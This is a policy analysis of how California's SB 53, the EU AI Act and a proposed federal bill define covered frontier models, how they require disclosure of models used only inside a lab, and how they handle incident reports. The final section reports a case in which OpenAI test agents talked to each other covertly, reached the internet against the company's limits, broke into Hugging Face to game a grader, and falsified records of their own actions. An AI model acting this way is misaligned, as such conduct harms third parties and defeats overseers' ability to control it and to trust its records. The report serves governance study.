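If the developer then spends another 1.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^26. The model becomes a frontier model under SB 53 and the federal bill, because both count later training. A law that counted only pre-training would not cover it. Counting later training matters more as developers get more of their improvements from post-training.

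The model in this example is only 5% over the threshold, and an outsider's estimate could easily be wrong by more than that because labs seldom publish N or D for their best models. The developer has better figures but also some discretion over what to count. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model may generate thousands of attempts that the developer then discards, and the statute doesn't specify whether the compute spent on them counts.

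Distillation leaves a wider gap. Suppose the developer uses its large model to write training text for a smaller one, with 2 × 10^11 active parameters and 20 × 10^12 training tokens. Training the smaller model takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. California's law counts compute from the original training run and from later modifications to "a preceding foundation model". The smaller model is a new one, so its teacher's training compute probably doesn't count, even though the smaller model might match its teacher on many tasks. In Europe, the smaller model's own training would put it over the threshold, and the Commission's guidelines also count compute spent on generating synthetic training data.

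A sharp threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports that some observers worry about this "regulatory cliff". In the example above, the developer could avoid coverage by cutting its reinforcement learning by slightly more than a third. A lab competing for the best model might not accept that loss, but a lab whose model is close to the threshold might give up the last few percent of training if it had little to gain from it.

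### How better methods erode a threshold

Even if every developer measured its compute honestly, a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, work that needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months, and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years.

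Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. At that rate, the same work would still need about 6 × 10^25 operations after a year, and the requirement would not fall below 10^25 for more than four years. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on a rate that researchers can only estimate. Reason, which broadly approves of the law's narrow scope, also points out that a fixed threshold errs in the opposite direction, because it keeps covering old, inefficient models after better ones fall below it.

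Erosion would matter less if leading labs spent their efficiency gains on ever larger training runs, because the best models would stay above the threshold and only less advanced developers' models would drop below it. California's legislators knew SB 53 left those developers out. They acknowledged in one of the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need additional legislation.

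But in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so even some models that advanced the frontier fell below the threshold. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

This weakens SB 53 even if Anthropic is a large frontier developer. "Most" leaves room for at least one model above the threshold, which would be enough to give the company that status. However, the statute's main duties cover only frontier models. The safety framework has to apply to the developer's frontier models, and release reports and incident reports are required only for those models. The law merely encourages developers to report incidents involving other models. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations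 could lead the field without triggering any of these duties. SB 53's duties on frontier developers wouldn't apply at all to a company that had never trained, or started training, a model above the threshold.

Epoch's list from May 2026 is consistent with this. The three models it placed above 10^26 all came out in 2025, and developers have since released better ones. The list is probably incomplete because Epoch has limited information, but it gives little sign that the threshold neatly separates the strongest models from the rest.

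The public may not have lost much information so far, because Anthropic publishes a safety framework and detailed reports on its models anyway. But California loses the power to require this disclosure. If Anthropic stopped reporting on models below the threshold, or a less forthcoming lab used similar methods, the state would have little basis to object under SB 53.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would probably bring many of these models back under the law. But at a sixfold yearly gain, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress. Legislatures would have to repeat the cut almost every year, and each cut would extend the law to more old models and small firms.

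### A threshold that officials can only raise

The federal bill would let an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security update the thresholds by regulation. It directs the Under Secretary to aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the Under Secretary could only raise thresholds.

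There are reasons to make the threshold easier to raise than to lower. As chips get cheaper, a threshold that only a handful of firms can reach today may later cover many ordinary ones. Legislators may also be reluctant to let an agency extend its own jurisdiction. But under this bill, officials could raise a threshold that proved too low and would have to ask Congress to lower one that proved too high.

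The bill would also stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. For this purpose, an AI developer is any entity that builds, trains or owns a model, with no minimum compute or revenue. A lab below the federal threshold would have almost no obligations under the federal act, and states apparently couldn't set their own rules for it on those subjects. It isn't clear how the word "new" would affect laws already in force.

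### Well-funded labs without revenue

The FRONTIER bill's "large" tier requires both revenue and spending, so a lab that has spent $3 billion of investors' money and sold nothing falls outside it. The lab wouldn't need a safety framework, a compliance audit or a registration, and wouldn't have to send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It also wouldn't have to file the report required on release, because it releases nothing. The government would therefore know little about the lab until something went wrong, although the lab would still have to report critical safety incidents and the Commerce Secretary could order it to stop in an emergency.

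Safe Superintelligence is the obvious candidate for this gap. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, planning to build a safe superintelligence before selling any other product. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, which shows that investors will fund a lab of this kind on a large scale. To be a current example of the gap, it would also need to have spent at least $1 billion and started a training run above 10^26 operations, and outsiders can't easily establish either.

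The gap might be narrower than it looks, because the bill doesn't define "gross revenues". If interest counts, a lab with $1 billion in the bank at 4% would earn $40 million a year and pass the $50 million mark in about 15 months. Accountants usually separate interest from a technology company's operating revenue, so a lab that wanted to avoid the tier could reasonably argue that interest doesn't count.

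The state laws have a larger version of the same gap because they use revenue alone, with a much higher threshold. Even a lab with a modestly successful product can avoid the heavier duties. A lab with little revenue but billions in the bank can also afford to comply, which weakens the argument that revenue tests identify the companies that can. Revenue is also a rough guide to how many people use a company's products, which helps a regulator assess the risks of release but is little help in assessing a model that stays inside the lab.

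Changing "and" to "or" in the federal bill would close most of this gap, but it would also cover some developers with substantial revenue and modest AI spending. Another option is to drop the revenue test. According to CSIS, a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, has no such test and would cover a model if its developer spent more than $5 million on that model's compute and more than $100 million on compute for its models over the previous 12 months. CSIS reports that the bill is not close to final approval.

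### Europe's exemptions for research

The EU's thresholds would cover more models than the American ones, but the AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which a developer built them and put them into service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

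A lab training its next commercial model can rely on the development exemption in Article 2(8) for much of the work. The exemption makes sense for a small team testing a prototype, but it applies equally to a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Another provision requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which could be before training ends. It isn't obvious how this duty fits with the exemption.

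Internal use is even harder to classify. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) treats whether the Act covers it as an open question and tests several ways to bring it within the law. The Act covers providers that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. It also covers users established in the Union and foreign providers whose systems produce output that people use there. An American lab that ran a model only in California might fall outside the first two categories but might still be covered by the third if its European staff used the output.

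The scientific exemption is the harder obstacle, as Pistillo recognises. If employees use a model for product code and legal questions as well as experiments, research is not its "sole purpose". The exemption more plausibly covers a model used only to design its successor, even though automated AI research is among the uses that worry safety researchers most. A regulator could argue that this work is commercial product development, not science, but the Act doesn't clearly distinguish the two.

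One of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding, suggests that a company's own general-purpose model counts as being on the market once the company builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. The recital makes an exception for models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product to others and don't affect people's rights. A lab's main coding model may well be essential to its products. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, a company could make a serious argument for either reading.

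### Foreign and open-weight developers

None of these laws excludes a developer just because it is foreign. The EU Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever they are established. SB 53 defines a frontier developer without mentioning location, and the federal bill covers entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". Enforcing the laws against foreign developers is harder. A Chinese or European lab with customers and offices in the United States has a business there to protect, but one that posts its weights online and earns nothing from American users has much less to lose. Such a lab may also fall below the revenue threshold.

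An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The American texts give open-weight developers no general exemption, and under the federal bill, releasing a model's weights is one of the changes that can require a new report. The EU Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

Open weights complicate coverage further when another company continues the training. Suppose a lab releases the weights of the model in the earlier example, which took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and another company downloads it and adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model is the same as if one company had done all the training, and its total of 1.05 × 10^26 operations is above California's threshold of 10^26. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person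 has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10^26 operations. On the most natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, even though the finished model is a frontier model.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. In this example, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25 operations, twice what the second company used. That company would therefore avoid a provider's duties too, though in Europe the original model would already be subject to the heavier rules.

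### What else could trigger coverage

The most direct alternative is a threshold based on capability, since lawmakers care about what a model can do. A law could cover any model that scored above a certain level on a set of tests, however little compute it used, which would deal with both efficiency gains and distillation. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related concern when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered, or more so.

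The main weakness of a capability threshold is that capability is hard to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure puts AI capability on a scale where each extra point means the same amount of improvement. This objection applies most strongly to claims about how fast AI is improving, and less to a legal threshold, which only has to sort models into those above and those below. But Lewis also argues that every benchmark measures something related to capability, not capability itself. That is a problem for a legal threshold too, because a model could score well on general reasoning and be of little use to a weapon-maker, or the reverse.

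Scores are also imprecise. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal threshold were 155, nobody could be sure whether the law covered that model. The developer would learn the model's score only after training, when much of the risk from theft or internal use had already begun. The developer would also have a reason to make the model do badly on the test.

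Spending is easier to check because companies already keep audited accounts. It also includes the many experiments that lead to a final training run, which are left out when only that run's compute is counted. CSIS makes this point about DeepSeek-R1, whose reported training cost of about $6 million excluded much of the work that led to it. But spending thresholds become less effective as costs fall, and companies have some freedom to decide what to label as AI development. The federal bill counts money spent on security and evaluation, so in principle a lab near the threshold could become "large" by hiring more safety staff.

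A law could also regulate the company as a whole. Once a developer qualified, perhaps through its total spending on AI research, its duties would cover all its important models and its internal research. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). It suits the situation Kaplan describes, where better algorithms drive much of the progress but compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for the research that finds them. A single Claude model might be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but Anthropic's whole research programme would still be clearly larger than a small firm's.

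A company-wide test does little about a small lab that builds something dangerous cheaply, or about the buyer of a stolen model. It could also burden a large company's harmless models unless the law separated them from the rest, which would bring back the problem of defining a frontier model. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies under common control, but not the revenue of a large investor without control, however much of the lab's work it pays for.

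A law that combined several tests would be harder to escape than one that used a single test. It could cover every developer above a spending threshold, and any other developer whose model passed a compute threshold or a capability test. The EU already comes close to this for models, with its compute presumption and its power to designate smaller models. The drawback is that a small developer couldn't be sure officials would leave it unregulated.

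California has to weigh these considerations soon, because the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. SB 53 directs the department to favour definitions that are simple, that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them, and that outsiders can verify. Compute and spending do better than capability on the first two criteria, but compute also does poorly on the third, at least while labs keep their figures secret. Singer and colleagues list the choice of covered companies among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Less than a month before the department's deadline, Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models fall below the current threshold.

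## What labs must disclose about models used only inside the company

A lab that clearly falls under one of these laws still has little to disclose before it releases a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. Before or when it deploys a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It doesn't have to publish these summaries if it gives the model only to its own employees.

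### Why release is the usual trigger

Release is a convenient regulatory trigger because it happens on a known date and outsiders can see it. Kwon and Casper trace this trigger to product safety law, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it. That is true of a toaster, but a company can use a frontier model for its own work for months before releasing it.

OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to Pistillo. Anthropic gave employees several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, and more of them adopted the model over time. Pistillo also cites METR's May 2026 estimate that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

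Suppose a lab starts using a new model internally in January and releases it in July. In between, the model writes code for the next training run, launches experiments and generates training data. The lab trains it further on its own codebase and connects it to more tools, so by March it may be much better at navigating the lab's systems than the version staff tested in January. Different teams make their own variants. In July outsiders can test the released version, but they can't test the variants that helped build its successor, which may already be in training.

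If one of those variants had a serious flaw, the damage might continue after the company stopped using the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three colleagues, warns that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the training data of later models.

Kwon and Casper find that the rules handle this kind of gradual change poorly. Some rules require reports at fixed intervals, which can miss changes in between. Others require a new report when a model changes materially but let the company decide what is material, so many small changes can add up to a large one without any of them counting as material. Their paper is a close reading of legal texts as they stood in January 2026, so it is good evidence of what a lab could lawfully leave out, but it doesn't show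 how often labs do so.

### What the present rules require

| Regime | Who files | What | To whom | Who checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Large frontier developers | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default | Office of Emergency Services | Nobody has a duty to review them | The safety framework, but not the summaries |
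| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | A safety framework, and a detailed report on each model placed on the market | European AI Office | The AI Office, which can request more information | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Large frontier developers | Summaries much like California's | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The Under Secretary must review each one | The safety framework, but not the summaries |

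In California, developers file through a portal linked from the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They file every three months by default, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing, and the statute doesn't require the office to agree.

A company must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so if it made no assessment in a given quarter, it would seem to have nothing to send. It can't skip assessments it has promised, because it must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages these risks, and must follow that framework. But the company decides how much to promise. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage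 catastrophic risks.

The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits with no meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Faster research isn't on this list, so a lab whose internal model doubled the pace of its work could leave that out if it judged that none of the listed risks had grown. It could also leave out any model trained with 10^26 operations or less, since the duty covers only frontier models.

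The law doesn't require anyone to review the summaries or act on them, though the office must review reports of critical safety incidents. Officials may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. The office's annual public report, which starts in January 2027, covers only incidents. The office must limit access to the summaries to people with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

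The law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. That should deter outright lies, but a developer can still write a vague summary, and the state gets no test data to check it against. New York's RAISE Act will require nearly identical summaries from January 2027.

The federal FRONTIER bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would fix some of these weaknesses. The Under Secretary would have to review every summary and agree to any alternative schedule, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. The bill would also require developers to review their safeguards before any internal use, avoiding SB 53's undefined term "extensively". For very large developers, licensed outside verifiers would have to examine internal use as well.

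The bill is weaker than California's law in two ways. Its ban on false statements covers only the reports developers publish on release, so it wouldn't apply to the confidential summaries. A general federal statute reduces this gap by making it a crime to lie to a federal agency, but prosecutors would have to prove intent. The bill also doesn't match California's requirement that the public framework describe how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

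Europe asks for more specific detail than California's law does, but probably later. Companies can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties. A signatory sends the AI Office a framework, which describes at a high level how it manages risk, and a Model Report on each model that poses systemic risk. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

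The Model Report is due only when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model that stays inside the company, European regulators mostly see the general framework and reports of any serious incidents. Even if the company later sells the model, regulators could receive the account of its internal use months after that use began.

### Does the EU Act reach a model that is never sold?

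The timing of the Model Report depends on what "placing on the market" means. In everyday English, a company that keeps a model for its own staff hasn't placed it on the market. Pistillo's paper, which first appeared in December 2025, examines whether the phrase could have a broader meaning in EU law.

The best argument for excluding such a model rests on the wording of Article 2. The Act distinguishes between a model, which is the trained network, and an AI system, which adds the interfaces and tools that let the network do things. Article 2 covers providers that put AI systems into service, including for their own use, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. A lab could argue that legislators chose this wording deliberately. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also supports the lab's case, because it excludes models used for research, development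 or prototyping before they reach the market.

Pistillo's most persuasive reply is that labs hardly ever use a model on its own. A model needs tools, permissions and access to computers to run experiments or edit a codebase, and once it has them it is part of an AI system. If the lab puts that system into service for its own staff, then under Recital 97 the model inside it "should be considered to be placed on the market". On this reading, a lab would have to give the AI Office a Model Report when its engineers start to work with the model, possibly months before any customer does.

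A second route is to read "market" more broadly. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The EU law on products linked to deforestation treats use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also include use for internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market. But on this reading, placing something on the market hardly differs from putting it into service, and the Act plainly treats the two as different. Pistillo concedes that the argument may fail for this reason.

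It would also be odd for the Act, which is concerned with systemic risk, to cover internal AI systems but not the general-purpose models inside them. A company could then have duties for a modest in-house tool but none for its most powerful model.

The integration argument seems the better of the two routes because it fits how labs work. But it rests on Recital 97, and a recital can't override the articles of a law. Pistillo relies on the same principle to reject a generous reading of another recital, on research. Recital 97 also makes an exception for some purely internal processes. And the lab would still have to use the model "in the Union", which is doubtful if the model never leaves California.

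A lab could claim the Act's exemption for scientific research. Pistillo suggests borrowing a test from EU chemicals law, based on the scale and purpose of the work. This would exempt a small controlled experiment but not an effort to improve the next product.

Kwon and Casper accept the integration argument and think it would bring most internal general-purpose models under the Act. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that regulators would see little more than a framework, because if a model counts as being on the market, its Model Report should be due as well. The AI Office could resolve much of this by stating when it expects the report.

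### Measuring how much research AI does

None of these regimes gives labs a full list of facts to report about their internal models. Charnock and his colleagues drew up fifteen questions on the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They define an internal model as any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the lab, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. If the definition excluded released models, labs might stop reporting on a model once it was released, even though staff might still use it with far more access than any customer has.

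They would start with four of the questions, which they think would be useful without costing companies much:

- What worrying behaviour does the lab watch for, and what will it do if it sees some?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

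A lab would answer the questions every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use of models changed significantly. The paper draws the questions from earlier research and from what companies already publish. Charnock and colleagues didn't test them on a lab, so the claim that answering them takes little effort is a judgement, though a reasonable one.

The last of the four questions is meant to measure how far AI has taken over AI research. A more obvious measure is the share of the work that AI does. Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code. That figure has little room to rise, and it doesn't show whether the code matters or who decided what to write.

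Companies can also ask staff how much faster they work. Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model. Even if that is accurate, research may not speed up as much. Suppose half of a project's time goes to coding and half to waiting for experiments to run. If coding becomes four times as fast and the waiting stays the same, the project takes 62.5% of the original time, so research is 1.6 times as fast. Companies can also easily inflate self-reports for investors or play them down for regulators.

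A lab could report what share of its internal computing goes to models working autonomously. Computing use is harder to fake because machines log it, but a lab could still lower the reported share without changing what the AI does. Suppose autonomous work takes 60 of 100 units of computing, a share of 60%. The lab could have an employee click "approve" between the steps of some long tasks, so that 20 units no longer count as autonomous and the share falls to 40%. It could instead add 50 units of routine computing to the total, which would also bring the share to 40%. Charnock and colleagues suggest averaging a related measure over the month before publication, which would let a lab save its heaviest internal work for other months.

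The share of changes that people review is closer to what an overseer wants to know, but it can also mislead. Suppose a lab's models make 10,000 changes a week, and 20 employees spend 40 hours each reviewing 2,000 of them. Each review takes 24 minutes on average. If the models' output grows tenfold and the same staff still review a fifth of it in the same hours, the average falls to 2.4 minutes. The lab would report a rate of 20% both times, although the shorter reviews are probably little more than a glance. A lab could also raise the rate by having people check many trivial changes.

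### A quarterly report on automation

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), addresses some of these problems. It would cover developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so a lab that meets these thresholds would have to report even if it has no product.

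The plan copies the rules for US-listed companies, which file quarterly reports and notices soon after important events. Each covered developer would report quarterly on the automation of its AI research, and would report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The reports would focus on figures that an examiner could check against records, such as the share of computing devoted to autonomous work in each of four categories of research activity. The developer's own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that AI has replaced, would only supplement these figures.

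The developer would also have to report what share of autonomous outputs a person examines, and whether that review is meaningful. The criteria include whether people can and do step in before the AI's work goes into wider use, whether they have enough information to judge its safety, and whether the volume and speed of the output still allow a proper assessment. In the example above, the 20% rate alone doesn't show that reviews took 2.4 minutes, but the report would show this if the developer also included the volume of changes and the hours its staff spent reviewing them.

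A further reason to collect these figures now, according to ARI, is that experts disagree about whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway acceleration or run into limits, and most of the evidence is inside companies that have reasons to keep it private. Regular figures from several labs would help to settle the question, but only if every lab counted in the same way. Accountants spent decades agreeing on the definitions that make financial reports comparable, but there is no agreed definition of an hour of autonomous research, and ARI leaves the measurement rules to the regulator.

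"Material change" has the same weakness as similar phrases in existing laws, since a developer may honestly believe that nothing material has happened. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties apply once the total computing a model uses for work inside the company passes a fixed threshold. This would be harder to dispute because it would apply whether the company called the work research or deployment. But it would also cover some harmless models and miss a dangerous one that did little work. A regulator could use both tests, with the threshold as a backstop.

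### Secrecy, security and paperwork

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Competitors could infer from a sudden shift in computing that a lab has begun a large training run, or learn a method that took years to develop from a description of how the lab uses its models. Publication could even make a race worse, because if one lab announced that it had doubled the computing it gives to automated research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same.

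The usual response to concerns about confidentiality is to give the regulator the details and the public only an outline. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing normalised figures instead of raw amounts of computing, and delaying publication of facts that are only temporarily sensitive. ARI would keep the filings confidential, use existing exemptions from freedom of information law to protect trade secrets, and require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators in banking, nuclear power and medicine already handle commercial secrets. Labs also publish some of this information voluntarily. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of Mythos before releasing it.

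Confidential filing addresses the worry about competitors well, but it leaves the public dependent on the few officials who see a filing to understand it and act. California has made filings confidential without requiring officials to review them, so the public can neither read the filings nor count on officials to do so. ARI proposes an annual summary of what all the labs reported, which would reveal little about any one company but would at least show whether automation was growing.

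The security objection is that a detailed account of a lab's monitoring could help a thief, a disgruntled employee or perhaps a misaligned model get past it. Charnock and colleagues reply that a company can publish how it trains a model to behave well, because this usually gives an attacker little to work with. They say that details of how its monitors and classifiers catch bad behaviour should go only to trusted outsiders through secure channels. Secrecy can also leave weaknesses in place. When David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, he found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about.

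Charnock and colleagues expect most of the reporting work to come at the start, when a lab has to list its internal models and decide who will report on them. After that, the lab could reuse test results and the summaries it already owes California. They cite a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that the length of a report should depend on how much the risk has changed, so a quarter with little change might need only a short confirmation that the last safety case still holds. Charnock and colleagues give no cost estimate and acknowledge that they didn't study the time and staff involved. But SB 53 requires these summaries only from developers with revenue above $500 million, for which a few employees' time is a small expense.

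Another objection is that disclosure may discourage labs from looking for problems, since they must report what they find. SB 53 makes this worse by requiring only summaries of assessments that the company chose to carry out. ARI's plan would protect developers that correct honest mistakes and would never penalise one for a truthful disclosure alone. That may not be enough, because a worrying report could still lead to an examination and stricter reporting duties. Requiring the same measurements from every lab each quarter would help more, because a company could no longer avoid bad results by not testing for them.

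## Incident reports and whistleblowers

A quarterly summary covers the risks a company chose to assess, while an incident report follows an unplanned event. The developer must report the incident by a deadline, and the authorities may then learn of a training run or test that no outsider reviewed in advance. This only works if the law counts the event as an incident and the developer notices it and reports it honestly. Otherwise, the authorities may depend on an employee who is willing to talk.

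Public records of AI failures are incomplete. The AI Incident Database had collected more than 2,000 reports by 2024, but *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) pointed out that it covered only tangible harm from deployed systems. The database left out near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as events that could have caused harm but did not.

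### What developers must report, and how quickly

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Any one of four events qualifies:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
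- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation meant to elicit such behaviour, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report an incident to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, a short, plain description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. New York's law will allow 72 hours, as would the federal FRONTIER bill.

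The EU AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", and sets no fixed deadline for reporting one. Under Article 55, a provider whose model poses systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Agent Liability EU summarises the definition as an incident that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious damage to property or the environment. The voluntary Code of Practice gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within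 60 days of resolving it.

The EU's rules therefore cover more kinds of harm than the American state laws, and the Code specifically includes cyberattacks. China deals with such attacks mainly through its cybersecurity law. Since November 2025, companies that run computer networks there have had to report major security incidents within hours. But the company that must report is the one whose network was attacked, and it may not know that an AI lab's test caused the attack.

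### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The most serious known incident of 2026 began inside OpenAI's training runs. It involved AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first warning sign to 12 May, when an agent left a message for other agents in an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents were supposed to work separately. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed.

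An internal team saw some of this in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided testing didn't need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the package service offline. The security team rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the agents' communication was, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests.

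One of these tests, ExploitGym, measures how well models can hack. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the company launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had set up on 8 July, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

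The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had found a shortcut to the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to check how they got them. They broke into Hugging Face mostly to look for clues about that grader. OpenAI's version of the grader ran no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

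On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online, and by the next day agents were running commands on the company's servers. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web. Agents then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems and kept it until OpenAI responded to a security alert on 19 July.

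Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, as The Record describes, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July and announced this the next day. OpenAI (2026) later added that the agents had also entered four accounts on other online services. The public learned all this because Hugging Face disclosed the attack and OpenAI then chose to disclose its agents' involvement.

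### Why California's definition did not cover it

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The clause on model weights doesn't apply, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury. Even if an outsider copied an entire frontier model, that clause would require a report only if somebody was hurt. The clause on catastrophic harm doesn't apply either, because the known damage is far below $1 billion.

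In everyday language, the loss-of-control clause is the closest match to the incident. For days, hundreds of agents acted on another company's servers against OpenAI's restrictions, without OpenAI realising it. But the clause also requires death or bodily injury. If it covered loss of control alone, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the incident.

The remaining clause, deception, is the only one that doesn't require harm. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI but noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The evidence is now stronger, because Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% had falsified small parts of them. The agents' reasoning, though, was always about fooling the automated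 grader, not people. Fooling a developer's grader should probably count as deceiving the developer, since staff use the same records to find out what a model did, but this is open to argument.

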